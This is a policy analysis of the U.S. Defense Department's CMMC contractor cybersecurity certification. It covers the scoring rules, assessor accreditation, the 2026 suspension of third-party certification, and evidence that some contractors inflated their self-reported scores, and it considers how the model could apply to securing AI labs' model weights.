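Company A can win contracts for the next 180 days, but Company B cannot, because its one gap is worth 3 points and the exception for 3-point gaps applies only to encryption. Company B could still pass if it introduced multifactor authentication for everyone and proved it before the deadline for new evidence. Otherwise it would need a new assessment.

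The reason for this seemingly odd result is that a thief with one stolen password could enter company B's network as an ordinary employee. When asked which measures had done most for its own security, the Cyber AB put multifactor authentication first. It is less clear that company A is safer than company B, since 20 smaller gaps may together pose more risk than one larger one. Company A would also lose its conditional status if it had one more 1-point gap, which would lower its score to 87.

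The score is therefore a poor way to rank companies. If an AI lab published a score of 107, its security would sound almost perfect, but readers would also need to know which requirement it had failed.

### How a firm becomes a C3PAO

A firm that wants to become a C3PAO applies to the Cyber AB, which passes the firm's name to the Defense Department's CMMC program office. DCSA then reviews the firm's foreign ties using the same questionnaire it gives companies seeking facility clearances. If the program office finds nothing disqualifying, DIBCAC assesses the firm's own network against the 110 requirements.

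Everyone who takes part in assessments must pass a government background investigation, which does not give them a security clearance. An ordinary assessor needs at least three years of cybersecurity experience and one year of audit experience. A team leader needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing. A certified assessor who is not on the team must review the quality of every assessment.

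Once the firm has met these conditions, the Cyber AB can give it interim authorization to issue certificates. Within 27 months, the firm must also comply with ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organizations that carry out inspections, and become fully accredited.

The rule also bars assessors from assessing a company they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment within the previous three years, to keep them from checking their own work. But the companies they assess still pay them, and the rule does not stop a company from shopping around for a C3PAO.

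The Cyber AB must itself undergo a DIBCAC assessment every three years and tell the department about all its planned sources of revenue. Departing board members must stay out of CMMC work for a year. If the Cyber AB investigates an assessor for misconduct, it must inform the department within 72 hours of opening the investigation.

On paper, the government retains a good deal of control over this private system. The department can send DIBCAC to any contractor whose certificate it doubts, and DIBCAC's findings override the C3PAO's. However, the department's inspector general has found lapses in how officials authorized C3PAOs.

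### From the first plan to Phase 1

Katie Arrington, a former cybersecurity executive and South Carolina legislator, led the work on CMMC from 2019 as the Defense Department's chief information security officer for acquisition. The first version of the standard, published in 2020, was more demanding than the present one. It had five levels, and every contractor that handled the covered information would have needed an outside assessment. Assessors would have checked both a company's security practices and how firmly those practices were built into its routines. Companies could not have postponed fixing any gaps.

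The department announced a redesign in November 2021, after complaints about cost and complexity. It cut the five levels to three and dropped the requirements it had added to NIST's. It also allowed self-assessment at Level 1 and for some Level 2 contracts, and introduced conditional status. In a 2021 report on the original program, GAO found that the department had not established measures to monitor whether CMMC was succeeding. This is a serious gap in the evidence for private certification, because the number of certificates doesn't measure whether foreign spies are stealing less.

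Rulemaking for the redesigned program then took about three years. The main rule appeared in October 2024 and took effect that December. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department also needed a separate rule to change its purchasing regulations. In the meantime, contractors could hire a C3PAO voluntarily.

Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, when the purchasing rule took effect. The department started requiring self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 for new contracts, and officials could ask for a C3PAO certificate instead if they thought a contract needed one. Phase 2, planned for November 2026, would have made those certificates a normal requirement for many contracts. Two more annual steps would have expanded the requirements to all applicable contracts, including extensions of old ones.

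### The argument for private certification

Arrington bases her case for CMMC on the failure of the earlier system. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, an August 2026 opinion article in Defense One, she writes that contractors "could simply promise they were following basic cybersecurity practices," with no verification. In her view, foreign adversaries noticed the gap long before Washington did.

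Arrington has little patience with companies that call CMMC too difficult. "What you're saying is you're noncompliant," she told them in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DoD's Arrington*. She argues that contractors handling CUI had already agreed to meet the 110 requirements before CMMC existed, so a company that says it can't afford them is admitting that it hasn't been meeting them. This is a good answer to complaints about the cost of security measures, but not to complaints about the cost of proving them to an assessor, which CMMC did add.

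The Cyber AB argues for private certification by ruling out the alternatives. The department cannot stop buying from industry or let suppliers neglect its information. The Cyber AB considers self-assessment a proven failure and says the department could not build a large enough inspection service of its own.

The Cyber AB's evidence on self-assessment includes its own experience. Although its purpose is to uphold the standard, its assessment of itself against the 110 requirements "lacked the necessary rigor" of the practice assessment it later paid for and of DIBCAC's official one. It blames a conflict of interest that most companies will share. The IT staff who do the assessment report to managers who may treat every problem the staff find as a sign of poor work. However, the official assessors who did better were government employees, so this experience supports outside checks in general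 more than private ones in particular.

The main argument for using private firms is scale. C3PAOs issued about 2,000 certificates in little more than a year and a half after the 2024 rule took effect, whereas DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities before then. By August 2026 there were more than 110 C3PAOs and more than 1,100 certified assessors, and the government did not have to recruit or pay any of them. These figures come from the Cyber AB and measure volume rather than quality, but they show that a market can produce assessors quickly when firms expect the government to require their services.

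The Cyber AB also points out that about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses that have met the 110 requirements themselves, which it takes as proof that small defense suppliers can too. But a C3PAO's staff are security specialists, unlike a machine shop's, which makes the comparison less convincing.

Arrington, who built the program, and the Cyber AB both have a stake in it, but both accept some of the criticism. The Cyber AB says that much of the documentation it had to produce did little for its security, and that it tailored some risk assessments to the wording it expected assessors to look for. This suggests that even honest companies may put part of their effort into passing the assessment rather than stopping intruders.

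Arrington argues that officials are inconsistent in deciding what counts as CUI, so two subcontractors doing almost the same work can face very different checks. She proposes using AI to flag likely CUI in contracts, with a human official making the final decision. She would not change the security requirements themselves.

### How the model would carry over to AI labs

CMMC could be adapted for AI labs while keeping most of its structure. The government would publish a list of security requirements for model weights and other important secrets, and an accredited private firm would check each lab against it. A senior executive would affirm every year that the lab still complied. A government team could reexamine any lab and overrule the private assessor. Congress has already passed a law aimed at extending CMMC to AI, though its reach depends on defense contracts.

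Arrington's main point applies at least as well to labs as to defense contractors. A lab's public account of its security is an unverified promise, and its security staff have the same reasons as the Cyber AB's security staff to avoid giving their managers bad news.

Labs would be easier to assess in one respect, because they know which files contain their model weights. Arrington's problem of deciding what counts as CUI would hardly arise with those files. The assessment boundary could include every machine that can process, store or transmit them, just as CMMC's boundary follows CUI. Drawing a boundary around training methods would be harder, since employees discuss them in messages and meetings.

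CMMC's system for keeping evidence would also suit labs. A government database describing every leading lab's defenses would be an obvious target for thieves. Under this system, each lab would keep its own files and the government would hold only their hashes.

The argument from numbers is much weaker for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that a government team could visit them all. The case for private assessors would have to rest on skill and trust. Private firms can pay market salaries to people who understand large computing clusters, which the government may find difficult. Some labs might be more open with a private firm bound by confidentiality than with a government that is also their customer and may want to regulate them.

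The small number of labs would also give assessors a much stronger reason to be lenient than C3PAOs have now. A C3PAO that fails a machine shop may lose one of thousands of potential clients. If the market were only five labs, an assessor that failed one would risk losing a fifth of its potential clients.

Vetting would need to be stricter as well. The Cyber AB wants the department to drop its own background investigations of assessors, which take several months, and suggests that commercial ones could replace them. It argues that assessors are unlikely to see any CUI during most assessments. An assessor at an AI lab, however, could learn enough about how to reach the weights to help steal them, even without seeing them. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit an assessor than to break in.

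A scoring rule for AI labs would need different priorities from CMMC's. Under CMMC, a company loses only 1 point for failing to divide sensitive duties among several people, and 1 point for failing to control where CUI flows on its network. It may put off fixing both for 180 days. At a lab, those two gaps could allow a single employee to copy the weights and send them out. A rule for labs could forbid deferring such measures, as CMMC does with multifactor authentication, so that even a lab with a high score would fail if one person acting alone could export its best model.

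CMMC's timetable also fits AI labs poorly. A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, and a lab may replace its computing clusters and its best model several times before it expires. According to the Cyber AB, a contractor that makes a significant change to a certified system must pay for a full new assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. The Cyber AB proposes assessing only what has changed and giving credit to companies that monitor their systems continuously. Both ideas would be more useful at a lab than at a typical defense contractor. The 180 days allowed for fixing gaps would probably also have to be shortened, because a thief can copy a set of weights in far less time.

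Level 3 may be a better starting point for labs than Level 2. At that level, a private firm does the long routine assessment, and government assessors then concentrate on defenses against the most capable attackers. DIBCAC could not assess thousands of companies this way, but a team of similar size could assess a few labs. The private firm would handle hundreds of ordinary checks, such as whether former employees' accounts still work, and the government team would use its intelligence about who is trying to steal the weights.

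## The case for self-assessment with selective government checks: the 2026 suspension of CMMC certification

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, four months before it was due to begin. Phase 2 would have made a C3PAO certificate a normal condition for winning contracts that involve CUI. The officials behind the suspension argued that certification was driving small suppliers out of defense work and doing too little for security. The department now relies instead on companies' own assessments, legal penalties for false ones and occasional government checks.

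### What the department suspended

Two officials issued memoranda that day. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, suspended Phase 2 and created a task force to review the whole program within 60 days. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment, told contracting staff how to carry out the suspension. The suspension also halted the two later phases, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).

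Duffey canceled the November start date and also took away officials' option to ask for a C3PAO certificate during Phase 1. *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD’s Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) quotes his instruction that they "must only include" self-assessments. Officials also had to remove C3PAO and Level 3 requirements from open invitations to bid and, over time, from existing contracts. MeriTalk reported that the department made the removal binding on September 3 through a formal deviation from its purchasing rules.

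The suspension did not change the security requirements. Contractors with CUI must still meet the 110 requirements, file their scores, affirm their compliance every year and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, point out that CMMC's strict limits on unfinished work also remain in force. Hypothetical company B, which lacked multifactor authentication for its office staff, would still fail, but it would now have to record that failure in its own assessment.

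The government can still check contractors. Davies said officials could "step in" at any time to assess a contractor in person or examine its documents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*. DIBCAC's authority for such visits comes from a separate contract clause, which the suspension did not change.

### What certification costs

Officials gave cost as the main reason for the suspension, but the published cost estimates measure different things. The lowest, from the Defense Department, covers a small company's first C3PAO assessment. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that this estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements because contractors with CUI have had to meet them since 2017.

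The law firm Holland & Knight published figures for the first-year cost of meeting the requirements, but *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) gives no source for them. The highest estimate for small companies comes from the federal Small Business Administration (SBA). That estimate appears to include new equipment, software and staff as well as the assessment.

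| Whose estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | About $102,000 | A small company's first C3PAO assessment and affirmation, including about $31,000 paid to the C3PAO |
| Holland & Knight | $148,200 | A small company's first year of meeting the requirements |
| Holland & Knight | $543,400 | A larger company's first year of meeting the requirements |
| SBA | $388,600 | A small company that assesses itself |
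| SBA | $593,800 | A small company that a C3PAO certifies |

The SBA's own figures weaken the case for blaming assessors for the cost. By its estimate, a small company that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds of the $593,800 that a certified company pays, so the suspension would save a small company about $205,000. On the Defense Department's figures, the saving would be less than $102,000, because the company would still have to prepare evidence and assess itself. Either saving could matter a great deal to a 20-person machine shop, but it would leave most of the SBA's estimated cost in place.

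Davies also said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. This is hard to reconcile with the SBA's other numbers, because it counted more than 120,000 affected small businesses, and at $593,800 each, their costs would total about $71 billion. The annual figure must therefore be based on costs spread over many years or on different assumptions.

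### The argument against certificates

In the memo suspending Phase 2, Davies called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand its supplier base quickly. Duffey said industry could not build fast enough while "drowning in peacetime paperwork and administrative bureaucracy," according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The country needs parts as well as secrecy, and the military loses a source of parts when a supplier gives up defense work.

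Callye Keen, who runs a small defense manufacturer in Virginia, described the choice to reporters: "Do I hire another engineer? Or do I meet CMMC compliance[?]" A company seeking its first defense contract is in a harder position, because it may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete with established contractors that already have compliant networks.

Some small companies face these costs even though they don't hold CUI and may never receive it. CSIS found that main contractors often demand Level 2 from all their subcontractors as a precaution, because they aren't sure who will need CUI later.

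Paperwork can also take money away from security. The universities' technology association EDUCAUSE told the task force that its members often spend more on managing and documenting compliance than on security measures. Cummings (2026) argues in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that less paperwork would let universities spend more on reducing risk. The Cyber AB's admission, against its own interest, that much of its own documentation did little for its security supports this argument.

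Davies's most far-reaching criticism is that CMMC measures the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a cybersecurity conference in September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). A certificate records a company's defenses at one moment, but an attack may come two years later. Davies added that the threat was growing with "the advent of frontier AI models" and attacks of unprecedented speed and scale.

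She also said CMMC does nothing to help a factory withstand an attack. CMMC's main purpose is to keep information secret. The machine shop that makes aircraft brackets could protect its drawings perfectly and still be unable to deliver if an attacker disabled its milling machines.

These are good criticisms of CMMC, but most of them apply to self-assessment too. A company that assesses itself uses the same 110 requirements, also every three years, and its score gives just as little information about the milling machines. If compliance isn't security, the department should change what it checks and how often, but that doesn't mean the company should do the checking.

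### Legal liability and spot checks

One way to replace certificates is to make companies liable for what they say about themselves. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs an affirmation without looking into it can be liable. The company can be liable even if nothing is stolen. Employees who know the affirmation is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

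Spot checks make the government more likely to discover a false statement. In one recent case, DIBCAC assessed LOGZONE, an Alabama company that held Navy contracts, and gave it minus 170 points out of a possible 110. In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy while failing to meet the contracts' security requirements, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

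This approach puts most of the cost on companies that lie or are careless. A company that protects its information well pays no assessor, and the government can concentrate its checks on the contracts that matter most. However, it works only if companies think they might get caught, and the department created CMMC because relying on unchecked promises had failed.

The suspension might make such cases harder to win. The government generally has to show that a false statement was material, meaning that it could affect the decision to pay. Latham & Watkins suggest that a contractor could cite the suspension as evidence that the department no longer considers CMMC compliance very important. The government could reply that the department has repeatedly said the 110 requirements still apply. Courts have not yet settled the question.

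Liability can also frighten honest companies. Fuentes and colleagues note that a C3PAO certificate would have given a contractor some evidence that it had acted in good faith. Without one, the executive who signs the affirmation carries more of the risk. EDUCAUSE asked for legal protection for organizations that follow official guidance and document reasonable efforts to comply. Such protection would be fair to a university that misread a technical requirement, but if it were too generous, a careless company could use its paperwork to escape liability.

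PreVeil, which sells compliance software to defense contractors, proposed a compromise. Small and medium-sized companies would assess themselves but keep evidence that the government could audit, with real penalties for misleading statements. Larger companies would continue to use C3PAOs. PreVeil would profit from a rule that required more evidence, but its proposal addresses the weakness of reporting only a score, which gives an auditor nothing to examine.

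### Continuous monitoring and attack tests

Davies has suggested a more ambitious replacement. She said cybersecurity must be "contiguous and continuous" and keep pace with the threat, and that the department wanted to move away from assessments at a single point in time. FedRAMP, the cloud authorization program, is already developing a process that lets companies automatically validate their security on a continuous basis.

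At the machine shop, software might check daily whether all staff use multifactor authentication, whether the firewall has changed and whether any computer lacks an important update. The shop or the government would learn about a new gap within hours instead of at the next assessment. The same reasoning supports attack tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. These tests can show whether several measures work together, which checking each requirement separately can't.

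Neither method would cover everything. Software can't easily detect whether the shop escorts its visitors or whether an employee would report a bribe. Even an attack test measures security at only one point in time unless the company repeats it often. Someone also has to check that the monitoring software covers every computer and that nobody has switched it off.

Continuous monitoring also conflicts with the department's wish to cut costs. A small shop would need monitoring tools and someone to respond to their warnings, which over three years could cost more than the roughly $31,000 it would pay a C3PAO. Monitoring would provide better evidence than self-assessment with liability, which is cheaper but relies on the company's word. Davies has argued for both less burden and more dynamic security without explaining how a small company would pay for that security.

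### The assessors' reply

Davies said on the day of the announcement that her office had not yet told the Cyber AB, the accreditation body. Two days later, the Cyber AB called the suspension "another momentary pause" and said that companies could still get certified. It wants to keep the certificates, but in its comments to the task force it supported cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate documents, and making assessors' interpretations more consistent.

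The assessors' main question is how the department will know whether its suppliers follow the rules. Davies acknowledged in September that this was "still something that we need to resolve." Katie Arrington, who led the original work on CMMC, warned in Defense One against loosening the standard.

C3PAOs can also find problems that companies don't know they have. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that CMMC assessments had uncovered violations of export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. The reports don't show how common such discoveries were. Penalties for lying have little effect on these violations when a company has misunderstood the rules and doesn't know it is breaking them.

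The suspension doesn't stop main contractors from demanding certificates for their own reasons, and some large ones still want proof from their suppliers. In April 2026, L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that handle CUI to submit proof of certification by July 30 where its government contract required it. After the suspension, Elbit Systems of America told its suppliers to check with their buyers before canceling a C3PAO assessment. Lockheed Martin is more flexible and lets suppliers skip its risk survey if they report a Level 2 result from either a self-assessment or a C3PAO assessment.

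If the main problem is that small companies can't afford an assessment, the government could also pay for it. A Senate bill would create grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments, but its $50 million budget would cover only 500 companies at the maximum amount. CSIS proposes ten-year loans that companies could repay through their contract prices, and several states already help small manufacturers with the costs. These measures would keep the outside check and reduce its effect on competition, though taxpayers would pay more of the cost.

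### The feedback and the task force

The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half of respondents supported pausing Phase 2 and seeking some reform. This is evidence of discontent, but the respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample of contractors. Internal summaries covered 997 responses, of which only 509 came from the defense industry, according to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of Federal News Network reporting by the security firm Hive Systems.

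The questions also invited complaints. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked companies to name their "top five most prohibitive cost drivers," burdens or operational challenges. It did ask which security measures reduced risk the most, and whether companies did self-assessments only for compliance. But in its seven questions, it did not ask whether outside assessors had found problems that a company's self-assessment had missed. The answer would have been the most useful evidence for choosing between self-assessment and outside assessment.

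Many respondents complained about expenses that would remain without C3PAOs, such as software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Some objected to the price of third-party assessments, and others said they did not know which information they had to protect. The SBA Office of Advocacy called uncertainty about CUI the "most frequently cited concern" among small businesses, and Davies's own office acknowledged that the department marks CUI inconsistently. Clearer markings would save money under either system because companies could leave more computers outside the boundary.

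The task force was due to finish its review in mid-September and then take about 15 days to write its recommendations. Its members came from several parts of the department, the White House and the SBA, whose cost estimates had helped prompt the suspension. Davies promised to publish the report and refused to rule out canceling CMMC.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, its options included:

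- more consistent guidance for assessors
- better marking of CUI and clearer rules on which systems need protection
- credit for work done under other cybersecurity standards
- different deadlines for fixing some gaps
- a move to the third revision of NIST SP 800-171
- a restart of Phase 2 in a narrower form

These options are much milder than the July announcement. Davies had asked in the memo for a framework that "replaces prohibitive, third-party compliance models," yet the task force considered bringing third-party certification back for some contracts. At the end of October, the department had not approved any option or set a restart date. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether it has decided since.

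Self-assessment may spread beyond defense. In June 2026, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed security requirements for CUI across nearly all government contracts. Contractors would attest to their own compliance, with no C3PAO or special government assessment. The council hoped to finish the rule by the end of the year.

### What this approach would mean for AI labs

The strongest reasons for suspending CMMC certification hardly apply to frontier AI developers. A lab that spends huge sums on a single training run would not leave the market over an assessment bill of a few hundred thousand dollars, or even several million. Assessors also would not face a queue of 100,000 companies. Exempting small AI companies that don't train frontier models would address most of the remaining concern about cost.

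Davies's objection to snapshots applies much more strongly to labs than to machine shops, because labs' systems change so quickly. Continuous monitoring could track how many complete copies of the weights exist, which accounts can export them and how much data leaves each cluster. Labs already have the engineers and automated systems to do this, so it would add proportionally less to their costs than to a small manufacturer's.

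An outsider would still have to confirm that the monitoring covered every cluster and that the lab could not change the readings undetected. As with CMMC's evidence files, the lab could keep the detailed records and send the government only hashes, along with any alerts.

There are so few frontier AI labs that the government could visit every one and examine only selected systems at each. If a lab didn't know which cluster inspectors would pick, or when, it would have to keep all of its clusters ready for inspection. Such checks could provide much of the benefit of a full inspection with less disruption.

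Legal liability would need more adaptation. The False Claims Act protects government money, so it usually would not cover a lab's false statement about the security of its commercial models. A law for labs would need its own penalties, which should apply to false statements even when no theft has occurred. It could also reward employees who report false statements, since a security engineer may know for months that one person acting alone can export the weights, while a visiting inspector could easily miss it.

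## Whether companies' own security scores can be believed

The three positions differ on how far the government can trust a company's account of its own security. Since July 2026 the Defense Department has relied mainly on companies' own accounts of how they protect CUI, as it did before CMMC. Some evidence from that earlier period shows what companies claimed and what outsiders found when they checked.

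### How companies came to score themselves

Defense contractors with CUI had to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, but for almost three years after that, they did not have to file a score. The government took a company's acceptance of a contract clause as a promise to comply. Starting on November 30, 2020, contractors had to post scores to a Defense Department database, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor.

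A company calculated its score by reviewing its own security plan. The U.S. Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) calls this a "basic" assessment and assigns it a confidence level of "Low" because the company generates the score itself. Government staff carry out the "medium" and "high" assessments. The department therefore knew from the start that the self-reported scores in its database were weak evidence.

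The filing was also very short. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) required a brief description of the system, the total score, the date of the assessment and the date by which the company expected to reach 110. A company with gaps could honestly file a low score and say when it expected to close them. But the database held nothing that would help an official check whether a reported score of 104 was true.

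### Why a company might score itself too high

Even an honest company can badly overstate its score, because the scoring rule gives almost no credit for unfinished work. Suppose a company has satisfied 90 percent of the 320 objectives behind the 110 requirements, with its gaps scattered at random. If every requirement had exactly three objectives, and the company had to satisfy all three, it would meet only about 73 percent of the requirements (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It would miss about 30 requirements and lose an average of nearly 3 points for each, so its correct score would be about 25. Its managers, knowing they had done nine-tenths of the work, might sincerely expect about 100.

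Some companies also give themselves credit for work they have only planned. *Logged Out* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns contractors against scores that reflect "planned or aspirational states."

Other contractors misread the rules. When government auditors asked one contractor why it did not fully use multifactor authentication, an official replied that the company had strong physical security and did not consider the measure necessary. A system administrator at another contractor believed that multifactor authentication was not standard for small businesses. Both companies' contracts required it. Employees with such mistaken beliefs could give their company too high a score without lying.

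Finally, a company may lie about its score. A low score could deter a customer, and for years companies had little reason to expect anyone to check a high one.

### What government assessors found

Auditors from the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General heard those explanations during an audit that the secretary of defense had requested in June 2018. *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) gives the results.

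The auditors chose a nonrandom sample of 26 from the 12,075 contractors that had defense contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no CUI, or it kept its CUI on government systems. They then added one contractor from an earlier audit, which made ten. They examined one of the ten only for a leak of classified information and tested the security measures of the other nine. All nine had contracts that required the measures in NIST SP 800-171.

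| Security failure | Contractors |
|---|---|
| Did not lock out idle users quickly enough or limit failed logins | 8 |
| Did not consistently use multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Allowed weak passwords | 7 |
| Did not fix known vulnerabilities in time | 6 |
| Did not protect CUI on removable media, such as USB drives | 6 |
| Did not produce and review reports of system activity | 3 |
| Gave users more access than their duties required | 3 |
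| Did not identify vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Lacked physical security measures, such as visitor logs | 2 |
| Did not oversee an outside firm that protected its network | 1 |
| Did not document and track security incidents | 1 |

The figure for multifactor authentication may be too low. The audit's summary counts seven contractors, but its detailed discussion lists two that did not use multifactor authentication at all and seven more that did not use it on every workstation.

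Some of the other failures are disputable because the auditors may have judged passwords and lockouts more strictly than the contracts required. The department's chief information office rejected the inspector general's recommendation to require 15-character passwords and 15-minute lockouts, saying that government-wide CUI rules prohibited it. A company's failure to fix known vulnerabilities is harder to attribute to differing interpretations of the rules.

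The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying contractors' security and did not always know which contractors held CUI. The audit shows that companies broke their promises, but it predates the scoring database and so can't show whether they inflated their scores. Inside Defense reported that another inspector general audit found similar failures to protect CUI among contractors doing military research.

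DIBCAC, the Defense Department's own assessment team, has examined many more companies. John Ellis, an official at its parent agency, said that only 25 percent of the companies in about 300 assessments met all 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network. Most of the companies therefore had not done what their contracts required, but they had not necessarily lied about it, since some may have filed honest scores below 110.

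*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a presentation by Henderson and Spence (2022), lists the ten requirements that contractors most often failed. Encryption with government-validated products came first and multifactor authentication second. A company that fails both can lose up to 10 points from its score.

Most of the others on the list are recurring tasks, such as fixing flaws, scanning for vulnerabilities, reviewing logs and testing the plan for responding to an attack. A company can set these up once and then neglect them. An employee who remembers buying the scanning software may mark the scanning requirement as met without checking when anyone last ran a scan.

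### Three measured gaps

Legal settlements allow a more direct comparison, because they sometimes disclose both the score a company filed and what an outsider found.

| Organization | Score it filed | What an outsider found |
|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 104 in January 2021 | A consultant's score of −142 in July 2022 |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 98 in December 2020 | No corrected score, but the government alleged that the 98 did not describe a real system |
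| LOGZONE | 110 in October 2021 | DIBCAC's score of −170 in February 2024 |

MORSECORP's gap was 246 points on a 313-point scale, which runs from −203 to 110. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* confirms that the company admitted the facts behind the gap. The company's own consultant found that it had fully implemented about 22 percent of the requirements and partly implemented some of the rest.

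The two scores were 18 months apart, so part of the gap could reflect changes at the company. But MORSECORP also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 21, 2021, the same day it filed its score of 104. A careful assessment seems unlikely to have produced that score so soon after the plans were in place.

Georgia Tech Research Corporation handles contracts for research at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* alleges that the corporation's security score of 98 supposedly covered the whole campus, although the campus had no single IT system, and that the environment behind the score was "fictitious" or "virtual." It also alleges that a campus lab doing sensitive cyber-defense research failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021,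 a year after the score was filed. In its settlement the corporation "strictly denies" the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

If the government is right, the weakness in this case differs from MORSECORP's. A company can follow the scoring rule faithfully and still report a misleading score if it applies the rule to the wrong system, and an official who sees only the score cannot tell.

LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110. About 28 months later, DIBCAC scored it at minus 170, a difference of 280 points. LOGZONE did not admit liability either, but in this case government assessors produced the lower score using the department's own method.

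### Contractors' doubts about their own scores

Surveys cover companies that no one has investigated. In May 2026 the polling firm Merrill Research surveyed 302 defense contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to them. MeriTalk reports that the contractors' average self-reported score has risen quickly, while their trust in it has fallen.

| Year | Average reported score | Extremely or very confident that their score was accurate |
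|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

These averages are evidence against the idea that nearly everyone cheats. A company that wanted to deceive the government would be unlikely to report a negative score, and even the 2026 average is 37 points below the 88 needed for conditional CMMC status. But only 67 percent of the respondents said they had filed a score, and the rest may have weaker security.

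It is less clear why confidence fell. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) presents the doubts as following the July suspension of outside assessments, but Merrill had finished its survey in May. CMMC's first phase, which began in November 2025, may have made executives look harder at scores they had to affirm, in which case the fall in confidence would be a sign of greater honesty. Alternatively, companies may have knowingly inflated their scores to win contracts. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

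Among respondents that had undergone an outside assessment, 63 percent said they had passed on the first attempt. Nearly all had paid for help to prepare. More than a third, then, apparently did not pass the first time despite preparing, which suggests that even companies making an effort misjudge their readiness.

CyberSheath profits when contractors worry about compliance, and so does Kiteworks, which sells secure data-sharing software and published its own survey the same week. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) found the two surveys broadly consistent. Both sponsors had reasons to ask questions that would reveal a problem, though CyberSheath had little to gain from reporting that the average score had risen 63 points since 2024.

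### How representative is this evidence?

None of these groups is a random sample of defense contractors, and the biases run in different directions.

The gap between claimed and actual scores is almost certainly larger in the settled cases than it usually is, because the Justice Department has little reason to pursue a company that claimed 100 and deserved 90. MORSECORP and LOGZONE show how far a score can be from the truth without the government noticing, but not how often that happens.

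DIBCAC's early results may make contractors look better than they are. Its 2019 pilot visited some of the department's "largest contractors," according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*, and its early assessments were voluntary. Large companies usually have security departments, and a company that expects to do badly is unlikely to volunteer. But DIBCAC may later have chosen some companies because it suspected problems.

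README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* concluded from DIBCAC's numbers that most defense contractors could not pass a rigorous assessment. That is probably right, since the inspector general's small sample and the contractors' own reported scores also suggest it. But applying the 25 percent figure to the whole industry would be a mistake.

The Defense Department could find out fairly cheaply how many of the scores companies file are inflated. If DIBCAC drew 200 filed scores at random and reassessed those companies, it could estimate the inflated share to within about 7 percentage points. DIBCAC has already done more than 200 assessments. The department could have used such an estimate to decide whether to suspend outside certification, and could still use one to decide whether to bring it back.

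### Whether the threat of a lawsuit keeps scores honest

Defenders of self-assessment reply that the False Claims Act, with its rewards for whistleblowers, gives companies good reasons not to lie. In October 2021, the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

The whistleblower rules uncover facts that a government official would struggle to find, because they offer large rewards to people who already know where the problems are. MORSECORP's own head of security brought the case against the company and received about $851,000, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the case against the university and shared $201,250.

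The threat seems to have done much less to prevent false scores or get them corrected. In July 2022, nine months after the initiative began, MORSECORP learned that its real score was −142, but it left the 104 in the database. It corrected the score only after it came under investigation itself, filing a 57 in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It reported 82 that October and 110 the following May.

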